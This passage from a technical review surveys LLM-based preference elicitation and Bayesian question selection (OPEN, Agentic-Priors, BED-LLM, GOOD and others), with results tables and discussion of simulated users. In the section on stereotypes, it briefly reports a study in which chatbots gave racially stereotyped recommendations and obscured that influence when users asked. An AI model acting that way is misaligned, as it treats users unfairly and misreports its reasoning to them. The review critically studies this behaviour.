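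If GPT-4 had ranked arts first and politics sixth, the averages would have been 0.13 for politics and −0.60 for arts. The program would have inferred mainly that the reader dislikes arts, rather than that they like politics. Both rankings give a 65% chance that the reader would pick politics over arts again. But when the choice is between a politics article and one on neither topic, the original ranking gives politics a 64% chance and this one gives it 53%.

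The real system then fits a normal distribution to the reweighted personas and draws new ones from it, because otherwise a few personas would hold nearly all the probability after several answers.

### What the OPEN study measured

Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people per condition through Prolific, a website for online studies. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then said which article they preferred in each of 15 pairs, which used real headlines and opening lines from the *New York Times*. The score, time-integrated delta accuracy, is the gain in test accuracy since before the first answer, added up over the session. A method that improves early therefore beats one that reaches the same accuracy late. Because the score subtracts the starting accuracy, it does not count a good first guess and so could not have shown the benefit of a well-chosen prior mean.

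Several comparisons changed one part of the system at a time:

- Prediction: given the same questions and answers, the learned weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did.
- Question choice: with the weights making the predictions, OPEN's pairs of articles were more useful than pairs chosen by GPT-4.
- Wording: when participants saw the lists of features and had to interpret them without GPT-4's wording, the results became much worse. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

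When GPT-4 also made the predictions, its open-ended questions elicited far more information than its pairwise ones. But OPEN's linear model accepts only a choice between two options, so it could not use free-text answers. OPEN still scored best overall, because predicting from weights helped more than asking open-ended questions.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one might well predict better from the same answers. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4's ranking helped, since no condition gave the ten topics equal spreads. The researchers also asked participants to rank the topics by importance, but those rankings predicted participants' choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. People apparently find it hard to say how much one topic matters relative to another, even when they can rank them.

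### Asking for the mean

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of every weight, under 100 rephrasings of the task, and mixes the answers into one prior. The method was designed for medical prediction, where the direction of a weight is often easy to guess. One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, and more bathroom visits obviously point to a higher risk. With the elicited prior, a linear model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

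Preference weights are harder to guess because they have no natural unit. Doubling all of a traveller's weights leaves their favourite option unchanged and only makes their choices more consistent. Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the language model for amounts of money, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. Their prompt describes a choice, for example between train, car and a proposed high-speed maglev line in Switzerland, and can add facts about the traveller, such as age, income, the purpose of the trip and who pays the fare.

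Suppose the answer is 30 francs for an hour, so a minute counts half as much as a franc. The program rescales the weights so that a typical price difference between the options lowers utility by one unit. If prices typically differ by 40 francs and journey times by 60 minutes, a typical time difference is worth 30 francs, so the mean weight is −0.75 for time and −1 for price. Where it makes no sense to price the features, as with credit cards whose details the dataset disguises, the language model rates each feature from −100 to 100 instead.

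The researchers set the spread themselves, at 1 for every weight. They had tried asking the language model for a plausible range around each amount, but had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the prior updated on choices as quickly as their own. They also tried setting the spread from the variation among eight separate answers. This narrower prior predicted 70.1% of the Swiss travellers' choices at the start, compared with 62.5% for the fixed spread. After six observed choices, the fixed spread predicted 72.4% and the narrower prior 72.1%, and the fixed spread's probabilities were clearly better. The eight answers varied because of randomness in generating text, and this variation is much smaller than the real uncertainty about a stranger.

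### How good the first guess is

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning turned off. The researchers tested it on seven datasets of choices, mostly from surveys, with 100 people held out from each. They compared Agentic-Priors with several alternatives:

- an uninformed prior, with every mean at zero;
- AutoElicit;
- in-context prediction, in which the same language model predicts the choices directly;
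- a hierarchical model, which learns the average weights, and how they vary between people, from the choices of several hundred other people or more.

The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly before seeing any of the person's own choices. Agentic-Priors appears twice, once given only a description of the task and once also given facts about the person.

| Dataset | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors, with facts | In-context, with facts | Hierarchical, with facts |
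|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

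When given facts about the person, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The hierarchical model did even better, so real data about other people remain the best source of a prior when such data exist.

AutoElicit did well on Swiss travel but worse than the uninformed prior on beer and electric cars. On electric cars it was also confidently wrong, with a log-loss (a score that penalises confident mistakes) of 1.28, compared with 0.70 for the uninformed prior. The comparison is slightly unfair to AutoElicit, because Arcanjo and colleagues had to write new prompts to adapt it to choices. Its code also never prompts the language model for how attractive each option, such as driving or walking, is in itself, which probably explains much of its poor result in London.

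Agentic-Priors can also do worse than the uninformed prior. On Chinese car purchases, its log-loss was slightly worse, although it predicted more choices correctly. Accuracy was similar with most of the seven other language models the researchers tried. The exception was the older Gemma 3 12B, which produced implausibly large sums of money and had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior on two of the three datasets tested. Small overestimates do limited damage, but an amount ten times too large can outweigh every other feature of an option.

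In-context prediction was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors, and on four datasets it fell further behind, by up to 17 points, as more of the person's choices became available. This supports keeping the update in an explicit layer, at least for a small model with no reasoning. It is little evidence of what the strongest current models would do with the same choices.

### How fast the data take over

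The advantage of a good prior mean can fade quickly. In the data on London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. But in the data on Swiss travel, US cars and credit cards, Agentic-Priors kept a lead of 2 to 4 points for as long as the researchers could compare all the users.

The researchers also estimated how many people a developer would have to survey for a hierarchical model to do equally well at the start. Measured by log-loss, it was about 6 to 40, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy, it was about 6 at most, except for beer, where the estimate was 65 with a very wide margin of error. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for quantities in fields such as health and finance, where priors from six leading models were worth about five samples of real data.

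An experiment that swapped parts of the priors shows most clearly how the roles of the mean and the spread differ. The researchers kept the language model's means but replaced their fixed spread with the hierarchical model's learned spread, including its correlations between weights. Accuracy before the first choice changed by at most 2 percentage points, but learning became faster on every dataset except Swiss travel. On credit cards, accuracy after 11 choices rose from 70.9% to 77.5%, close to the hierarchical model's 77.9%.

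A good spread is therefore useful once an assistant can observe choices or ask questions. OPEN gets its spread from a ranking, which is a crude substitute for measuring it. The ranking can't express, for example, that people who like one topic usually like another. Agentic-Priors doesn't ask the language model for a spread because the model's answers were so overconfident.

### A prior from the person's own request

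*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) bases its prior on a person's description of what they want. In route planning, someone might ask for a safe, scenic drive with the family. A language model suggests several sets of weights for features such as safety, speed and scenery, and the prior favours weights close to these suggestions. The person then chooses between pairs of routes, and the weights are updated using the Bradley–Terry formula.

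After five choices, MAPLE with a small language model predicted 85% of further choices, compared with 79% for B-REX, a method that learns from choices alone. The gap narrowed as the number of choices grew. All the answers came from simulated people. MAPLE's update treats a choice and the person's explanation of it as separate evidence, although an explanation such as "A looks safer" partly repeats the choice of A.

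A test in a simulated home shows that weights can predict choices reasonably well and still be bad. With GPT-4o-mini, MAPLE predicted choices about as accurately as B-REX, at 83% and 82%. But when a robot acted on MAPLE's weights, its behaviour fell short of the best possible by 3.90 points of cost, compared with 1.40 for B-REX. GPT-4o-mini had badly misread some of the instructions. A planner looks for the action that scores highest under the weights, so an error that rarely affects a comparison between two given options can still lead to consistently bad behaviour.

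### What a fixed list of features leaves out

OPEN uses the same ten topics for everyone and never adds to them. Suppose a reader avoids distressing stories, whatever the topic. If most of the politics articles are grim, the reader keeps rejecting them, and the program infers that this person dislikes politics. It will then give a low rank to a cheerful profile of a politician that the reader would have enjoyed. More answers of the same kind only strengthen the wrong inference, because the program's hypothesis set doesn't include the true explanation.

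GPT-4's made-up headlines can cause a similar error. A headline about volcanoes in Iceland might represent science and travel, but a reader may choose it because they like Iceland, and the program would still attribute the choice to science and travel. Because the program adds up weights, it also can't represent preferences that depend on combinations of topics, such as enjoying science articles only when they concern medicine.

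Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) object in *GUIDE* that features invented by a language model may not predict real decisions. Their system recommends investment portfolios. It builds its features from measured properties such as volatility and fees, and takes its priors from a survey of American investors. During the conversation, a language model can propose a new feature, such as concern for sustainability, but the program accepts it only if it corresponds to a measured property that the existing features don't cover. The language model also scores free-text remarks against each feature, so the system can update the weights using the kind of answer that OPEN had to discard.

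Tiwari and colleagues tested versions of GUIDE on five types of simulated investor. They measured regret, the gap in value between the best portfolio and the recommended one. After one question, average regret was 0.442 with neither survey priors nor new features, 0.444 with survey priors alone, and 0.279 with both. GUIDE's early advantage thus seems to come from adding missing features rather than from the survey priors. More elaborate questions did not always help, since after 15 turns a version limited to pairwise questions had a regret of 0.027, compared with 0.081 for the full system.

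OPEN began at 0.678 in the same tests, but the tests favoured GUIDE. OPEN used a smaller language model and had to describe each portfolio with yes-or-no features. The simulated investors also valued each portfolio as a weighted sum of measured properties, just as GUIDE assumes. Real investors may care about things that no dataset records, and GUIDE's rule for new features would reject those.

### Personal facts and stereotypes

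A prior mean based on someone's age, gender or income applies a guess about a group to one person. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked about this influence, the chatbots' replies obscured it. Removing explicit labels from a prompt may therefore not prevent stereotyping. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* raises the related privacy concern that a few details can be enough to predict a much wider range of personal characteristics.

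An explicit prior at least makes the problem easier to find. A developer can run the Agentic-Priors prompt with and without a traveller's gender and measure how much the answer changes, in francs per hour. For medical prediction, Capstick and colleagues suggest uninformative priors on any feature that could carry unwanted bias, directly or indirectly. For preferences, the closest equivalent is to leave sensitive facts out of the prompt.

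The accuracy figures suggest that this would often do little harm to accuracy. Facts about the person significantly improved the first guess on Swiss travel, London trips and beer. On the other four datasets, accuracy was lower with the facts, though the difference was statistically significant only for credit cards. The only personal facts in the credit card data were age, gender and income, whereas the London data recorded whether someone had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass. Facts that limit what a person can do, or describe what they already do, may be more useful than demographic ones. However, the car surveys also recorded relevant details, such as access to home charging, and these didn't help.

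A person's choices can correct a stereotype in the prior, but a very confident prior takes many choices to overturn, just as an overconfident sentence score in CLIPS takes many moves to cancel. In the surveys that Arcanjo and colleagues used, the design determined which options people saw, so everyone could provide this evidence. A deployed assistant that assumed an older buyer disliked electric cars, and so showed them only petrol cars, would never observe a choice that proved it wrong. An assistant that selects questions by expected information gain would rarely ask about a preference that is nearly certain under its prior.

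## BED-LLM: the language model supplies both the guesses and the answer probabilities

In BED-LLM, the system that Choudhury and colleagues built, a guess about the person can be any piece of text, from a single name to a paragraph about someone's taste in films, whereas OPEN can learn only about the ten topics on its list. The language model writes the guesses and the questions, and it estimates how probable each answer would be if a given guess were true. The explicit layer does the arithmetic, picks the question and keeps track of which guesses remain. "BED" stands for Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that treats each question as an experiment and looks for the one expected to reveal the most.

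Most of the tests use the game 20 Questions, in which one player thinks of an animal, a celebrity or a thing and the other tries to identify it. Here θ is the hidden target instead of a preference, so the system's guess is easy to check.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn has six steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of guesses that fit the conversation so far. The program aims for at least 15 and tries up to three times.
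2. The program checks each guess against every earlier answer. It puts the guess in the prompt and reads off the probability of the answer that the person actually gave. If any of these probabilities is below 0.2, it rejects the guess.
3. It adds the guesses that have survived from earlier turns and gives every guess the same weight.
4. The language model proposes 15 questions, preferably ones that divide the guesses into groups of similar size.
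5. For every pairing of a question with a guess, the language model supplies the probability of each possible answer. The program uses these to estimate each question's expected information gain.
6. The program asks the question with the highest estimate, records the answer and starts again.

If only one guess is left, the program asks whether it is the target.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the fifth step with a celebrity who is male and was born in the 20th century. The guesses include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley. The numbers are illustrative, in bits:

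| Question | Uncertainty about the answer now | Uncertainty if the target were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A simpler case with four guesses shows how such numbers arise. Suppose the language model gives "yes" to "European?" a probability of 0.98 for Laurie and Banksy and 0.02 for Obama and Irwin. The average is 0.5, so the answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit. Once the target is known, the answer is nearly certain and its entropy falls to 0.14 bits, so the question should yield about 0.86 bits. For the music question, suppose the four probabilities of "yes" are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is again 0.5 and the entropy 1 bit, but knowing the target hardly helps predict the answer. The average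 remaining entropy is 0.99 bits, so the question yields about 0.01 bits.

### The forerunner with yes-or-no likelihoods

*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) describes a similar system for shopping. The system's hypotheses are ten given products of one type, such as HDMI cables, and its prior is uniform. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and judges whether each possible answer is consistent with each product's description. The likelihood is 1 if the answer is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The program then picks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about which product the user wants.

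In 150 shopping tasks, this method did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. GPT-4 also played the shopper, so the same model both gave the answers and interpreted them.

If every likelihood is 0 or 1, no later answer can restore a guess that was wrongly ruled out. If GPT-4 wrongly ruled out the true product once in every 20 answers, it would lose that product in about 19% of four-question conversations. Likelihoods of 0 or 1 also make the last term of the information gain formula zero, because each guess is supposed to determine the answer. The best question is then the one that splits the guesses most evenly. If a language model has to say yes or no to whether each person on a list, such as Hugh Laurie, prefers thrash metal, its arbitrary answers might split the list in half and make the question look ideal. BED-LLM avoids this by keeping the intermediate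 probabilities. Computing the last term takes no extra calls to the language model, because both terms use the same answer probabilities.

### Two orders, two sets of beliefs

The larger difficulty is that a language model does not have one consistent set of beliefs about guesses and answers. A program can get the probability of a guess θ together with an answer y to question x in two ways:

- Guess first: P(θ) × P(y | θ, x)
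- Answer first: P(y | x) × P(θ | x, y)

The two products are equal if they come from a single joint distribution. Similarly, *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a true probability distribution gives a passage of text the same total probability in any fixed order, including forwards and backwards. But a program needs different prompts to get the two products from a language model, and the results are not guaranteed to agree. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example of a two-word sentence in which each word is "yes" or "no". Estimates that start from one word give a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that both words are "yes", while estimates that start from the other word give 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

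Smaller disagreements can also change what an assistant does. Take the shopper who says "nothing that upsets my stomach". The earlier calculation, which started from the guess, gave a probability of 0.06 that the shopper is dairy-free and makes this remark, and a posterior of 0.6 that the shopper is dairy-free. Now suppose the program gives the language model the remark and asks directly for the probability that the shopper is dairy-free, and the model returns 0.9. The remark has an overall probability of 0.1, so the joint probability is now 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the earlier example with butter and margarine, a question about dairy is worth 2 points if the posterior is 0.6 but only 0.5 points if it is 0.9. If the bother of answering subtracts 1 point, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second.

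Choudhury and colleagues call the guess-first order the prior–likelihood pairing and the answer-first order the data–estimation pairing. BED-LLM uses the prior–likelihood pairing for three main reasons.

The first is that the prior–likelihood pairing needs exact probabilities only for answers, while guesses need only be sampled. When the possible answers are "yes" and "no", or the letters A to E, the program can read their probabilities directly from the model. The data–estimation pairing needs a probability for each guess. If a guess is a paragraph about someone's taste in films, its probability is hard to compute and depends heavily on wording, so the resulting entropy is a poor measure of how uncertain the model is about the person.

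The data–estimation pairing also makes the assistant's current beliefs depend on the question it is considering. To find the current probability that the shopper is dairy-free, the program averages over the answers the shopper might give. It could get 0.3 while considering a question about cheese and 0.5 while considering one about dessert, although the shopper has said nothing new. Expected information gain compares uncertainty before and after an answer, so it needs one fixed starting point.

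The third reason is that the calculation should match how the system will update its beliefs. The prior–likelihood pairing predicts the effect of applying Bayes' rule, whereas the data–estimation pairing predicts the effect of adding the answer to the prompt and letting the language model guess again. BED-LLM's procedure is somewhere between the two, but the paper argues that it is usually closer to Bayes' rule because the filter removes so many guesses and keeps the consistent ones from turn to turn.

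The data–estimation pairing could still suit a task with few possible preferences and free-text answers. For example, an assistant choosing among three diets can give a probability for each, but it can't list every possible reply to "What did you eat yesterday?"

### A proposer of guesses more than a prior

The guess-first order needs a prior over the guesses. BED-LLM has the language model write a single varied list of guesses, then gives each the same probability. It does not use the model's own probabilities because they are too concentrated on a few guesses, such as Vincent van Gogh in a game about famous people.

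Equal weights are reasonable for 20 Questions, where the researchers chose a mix of common and obscure targets, but they describe shoppers poorly. If one in five shoppers avoids dairy and one in fifty avoids shellfish, BED-LLM still assigns equal probability to the two guesses when both are on the list. Repetition can also distort the weights. The program removes duplicates, but two paragraphs can describe nearly the same taste in different words, which gives that taste twice the weight.

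The filter also discards information that Bayes' rule would use. Suppose the person's answer has a probability of 0.95 under one guess and 0.25 under another. Starting from even odds between the two, Bayes' rule would give the first guess 79% after one such answer and 98% after three. BED-LLM would still treat them as equally probable, because both pass the 0.2 threshold each time.

Answers with probabilities just below the threshold cause the opposite problem. If the true guess gives the person's answer a probability of 0.15, Bayes' rule would lower the guess's weight, but later answers could raise it again. BED-LLM instead rejects the guess. Because the program checks every guess against the whole conversation, it will reject this one again whenever the language model proposes it, so one surprising answer can remove the true guess from the hypothesis set. The 0.2 threshold is especially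 awkward for questions with five possible answers, because a guess that has no bearing on such a question would give each answer a probability of about 0.2.

BED-LLM uses a joint distribution to choose its next question, but not to update its beliefs from one turn to the next. This lets it add new guesses at any point in the conversation, which a strict Bayesian update over a fixed list can't do.

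### What each part contributes in 20 Questions

The researchers used 100 targets in each of three categories and never showed the questioner the list of targets. They also tested several versions of BED-LLM with one part changed. The table gives the percentage of targets that each method had identified by the end of the game, using GPT-4o:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
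| Prompted to ask questions | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Even split of filtered guesses, with each guess fixing the answer | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, picking the most unpredictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM with the data–estimation pairing | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM, with the language model picking the question | 70 | 50 | 42 |

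The filter makes the largest difference. Without it, BED-LLM relies on whatever guesses the language model produces from the conversation, and its success rate on animals falls from 93% to 25%. This is worse than plain prompting, so calculating information gain carefully does not help when the list of guesses is wrong. In one game, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks among its next guesses after the person had already said that the target was male, and the filter removed both.

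Allowing for uncertain answers matters more in some categories than others. On animals, splitting the filtered guesses evenly reached 83%, perhaps because most questions about animals have clear answers. On celebrities it reached only 63%, against 86% for the full method. Most of that gap comes from subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known. With the intermediate probabilities but without the subtraction, the success rate was 64%.

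One version let the language model judge which question was most informative, choosing from the same kind of candidate list as BED-LLM. Its low scores show the value of explicitly calculating how informative each question is.

BED-LLM had the highest success rate with all six language models in all three categories, and on average it beat plain prompting by 37 percentage points. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are no longer current, so the advantage over a newer model's own questions could be smaller.

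Another test bears on whether the language model's likelihoods can be trusted. If a guess completely describes the target, the earlier conversation should not change how probable an answer is. But including the conversation in the prompt lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category, often by only a few points. With GPT-4o on animals, the rate fell from 93% to 86%. BED-LLM therefore scores each answer without the conversation. Kim and Kang similarly found that earlier text changes the score of an unchanged answer.

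A full set of 100 animal games on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 26 minutes with plain prompting, about two and a half hours with BED-LLM, and 41 hours with the data–estimation pairing.

### Film preferences

The film study is closer to helping someone with a preference. Choudhury and colleagues took 200 people's ratings from the public MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 turn each person's ratings into a paragraph about their tastes. A language model then played a user with that profile. The questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific answers and "none of the above". After each answer, it recommended ten films, which the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5.

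BED-LLM's film recommendations scored higher than those from plain prompting, but the gains were smaller than in 20 Questions, perhaps partly because plain prompting was already fairly good at this task. A few sensible questions about genre reveal a lot, and someone can enjoy a recommended film even if the questioner has only a rough idea of their taste, whereas a nearly correct guess in 20 Questions counts as a failure.

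Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer did no better than plain prompting. The researchers give the example of a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about taste in films.

Unlike REVOIR, BED-LLM does not account for whether an answer would improve its recommendations, so it might ask about silent films even if it would never recommend one. It also has no rule for stopping when another question is not worth the user's time, and in the film study it always asks five questions.

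### What simulated users leave out

When the same language model plays the questioner and the user, the questioner's likelihood is almost perfectly specified, because it predicts the answers with the model that will produce them. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tested BED-LLM with different models in the two roles. It kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and in the film study its benefit was clearest when the two models came from different families, so the method can evidently tolerate some misspecification.

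But two language models probably differ from each other less than either differs from a person. Both learned from similar text and answer from a short written description. A real film viewer may have no settled view about "character-driven drama", misread a question, or pick an answer because it sounds respectable. BED-LLM's filter would treat the resulting answer as evidence and could reject an accurate profile because of it.

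The researchers in the film study could have partly checked their results against real people by holding back some of each person's actual ratings and using them to test whether the recommendations matched what the person liked. Instead, they used all the ratings to write the profile and had a language model judge the recommendations. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, has a stronger design. It pairs a human experiment with a simulated one in which GPT-4o receives each participant's own profile, so the two sets of preferences can be compared person by person.

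Direct comparisons have found consistent differences between simulated and real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when a conversation went wrong. Many of the models also gave more favourable ratings than people did. An assistant tested only on such users would get clearer evidence about preferences, and fewer corrections, than it would from real users.

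In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Some of the gains in this literature are no larger than that. Simulated users made the assistant look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a system tuned on simulated users could work less well for those groups without this showing up in tests.

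In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested preference inference by having an assistant summarise articles and learn a user's style from the user's edits, which adapted each summary for an audience. When GPT-4o played the user, two ways of learning from edits beat a baseline after a single article. With 30 people, showing the assistant earlier edits as examples brought no significant improvement over the session. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did bring a significant improvement, but the participants in that group seemed tired and mostly just cut sentences, so the researchers were reluctant to credit the method. For an audience of children, GPT-4o's edited summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The human groups had only 8 to 13 people each, but the experiment shows that a method can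 learn quickly from simulated behaviour and still fail with real people.

More realistic simulators may not solve the problem by themselves. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which draws on 442,516 real sessions, concludes that a simulator can score well on existing realism tests without giving feedback useful for evaluating an assistant.

These limitations don't undermine the comparisons between versions of BED-LLM, because every version faced the same simulated users. The results are good evidence that filtering and the prior–likelihood pairing help when answers are consistent and cooperative, but weak evidence about how many questions a real person would need to answer or how satisfied they would be.

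### Training the questions into the model

Several systems from 2026 avoid BED-LLM's long calculations by training a language model to ask informative questions directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, ASIG. During training, a program scores each question using BED-LLM's estimate of information gain and adds a reward for identifying the target. After training, the model writes its next question without maintaining a list of guesses, which made it 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM.

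The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 20 categories, such as fruit and furniture, and tested them on animals and plants. The table shows the percentage of targets identified:

| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion parameters, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
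| 14 billion parameters, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. BED-LLM did better on plants, but with the larger model it scored below plain prompting on animals. Its scores here are also far below those Choudhury and colleagues reported, such as 63% on animals with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Different scoring probably explains part of this gap. Hartmann and colleagues required the questioner to name the target in one of its 20 questions, while Choudhury and colleagues also gave credit if the system's best guess at the end was right. Hartmann and colleagues also used a reimplementation of BED-LLM and different language models.

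ASIG's training signal comes from the model being trained, so a weak model learns from its own poor guesses and likelihoods. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) present AR-BED, which replaces the guesses with a fixed list of 200 equally weighted animals and uses the larger GPT-5 to estimate the answer probabilities. AR-BED also trains the reasoning that the model writes before each question. The trained model, a small version of Gemma 4, identified 43% of animals that had not been its training targets, and it outperformed BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories. A game took 39 seconds on average, compared with 2,376 seconds for BED-LLM.

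AR-BED needs neither the list nor GPT-5 after training, but the choice of list still affects its behaviour. When Kriz and colleagues trained it on 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, its success rate on animals fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. "Is it a mammal?" is a useful question about animals in general, but it earned no reward when every animal on the list was a mammal. The same could happen with preferences. If every shopper in the training data ate meat, training would not reward the model for asking about vegetarianism. A developer could add the missing guess to BED-LLM's list, but this fix isn't available for AR-BED after training because it no longer uses a list.

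Training can also reward questions that help the model choose better ones later. BED-LLM considers only the next answer, so it gives no value to a question that reveals nothing by itself but shows which questions to ask afterwards. Asking who else is coming to dinner might be such a question. Kriz and colleagues built an artificial diagnosis task in which one test revealed only which of the other tests would be informative. A model rewarded for the information from its next two tests learned to start with that one. After five tests, its results identified the disease in 75% of cases, compared with 30% for a model rewarded only for the next test. In ordinary 20 Questions, looking further ahead made little difference.

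Evidence that these skills carry over to other tasks is mixed. On MediQ, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations, ASIG raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and left the larger model's almost unchanged. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate version of AR-BED on disease-guessing games. Its questions raised diagnostic accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties outside its training. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 cases, and GPT-5 made the final diagnosis from the answers the trained model collected.

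Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) describe the trained system closest to preference inference in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. They first wrote a conventional Bayesian program that learns a user's weights on eight film attributes from ten comparisons between films. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate both the program's questions and a written summary of its beliefs, including its estimated weights. The score is the rank of the recommended film among 40 unseen ones, scaled so that 0 is the user's favourite and a random pick averages about 0.5. Training improved the model's score from 0.496 to 0.100. The Bayesian program scored 0.071, and the best language model previously reported on this benchmark scored 0.16.

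Models trained only to imitate the questions gathered much of the information they needed but did not turn it into a good recommendation. The skill also did not transfer to a type of task that the researchers left out of training. The system does recommend films, but its simulated user is much simpler than the one in the BED-LLM study, because it scores every film by adding up the same eight attributes that the Bayesian program tracks and never gives an inconsistent answer.

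## GOOD: goals proposed by the language model during conversation

Ma and colleagues extend the assistance game to goals that change during a conversation. For example, a shopper may start out wanting "things for a cake" and settle the details only while talking. In GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a language model writes, deletes and compares lists of goals as the conversation goes on. BED-LLM can also add new guesses during a conversation, but it assumes that the target stays the same, which suits a guessing game better than a shopping trip.

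### A set of goals in place of one preference

In the standard assistance game, θ is a single preference that stays fixed. Ma and colleagues replace it with a set of goals in ordinary language, whose number and content can change from step to step. They call the result an open-universe assistance game, after a type of planning problem in which the program doesn't know in advance what objects exist. Three parts of the game change:

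- The state consists of the state of the world and the person's current goals.
- The transition function gives the probability of the next set of goals as well as the next state of the world.
- The reward is the number of current goals that the state of the world satisfies.

In the paper's example, a shopper's goal begins as "buy cake ingredients" and becomes "vanilla cake for 12". After a clarifying question, "no dairy" is added to the set of goals. As items go into the basket, the goals they satisfy are removed from the set.

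Counting goals is a crude way to score a basket, because an allergy counts for no more than a favourite brand. Suppose a shopper has four goals: a vanilla cake, enough for 12, a particular flour and no dairy. A basket that contains butter but meets the other three goals scores 3, the same as a dairy-free basket where only the flour is wrong. An empty basket also satisfies "no dairy", so if the method removes satisfied goals, it could remove this one before the shopping starts. Ma and colleagues say that the framework can accommodate richer preferences than goals, which this shopper would need.

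Exact inference is intractable when a goal can be any sentence, so GOOD approximates it, using a language model for most of the steps. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that its beliefs converge on the truth.

### One shopping trip, step by step

GOOD keeps several lists of goals, and each list is a guess at everything the person wants. At first there is only a placeholder called "Baseline", which stands for any list not yet written. After the shopper mentions a cake, a round proceeds as follows:

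1. The language model proposes a few new lists of up to eight goals each. They can include things that the shopper hasn't mentioned, such as chocolate or party decorations.
2. The language model picks out lists to remove. The program also drops lists that have lost too many comparisons.
3. The program samples 30% of the possible pairs of lists and has the language model choose the list in each pair that better represents what the shopper wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If the two seem equally likely, both get a smaller win, and if they seem equally unlikely, both get a smaller loss.
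4. The program estimates each list's win rate and labels the list "certain" or "uncertain".
5. The language model reads the labelled lists and the conversation, then chooses what to do. It can search the shop, change the basket, ask a question, ask for confirmation or buy.

Suppose the shopper now says the cake is for 12 people and should be vanilla. The chocolate lists start losing their comparisons, while two vanilla lists, one with butter and one without dairy, remain uncertain. The assistant asks about allergies and learns that one guest can't eat dairy. The dairy-free list then wins its comparisons and becomes certain, so the assistant adds margarine and oat milk to the basket and asks the shopper to confirm it.

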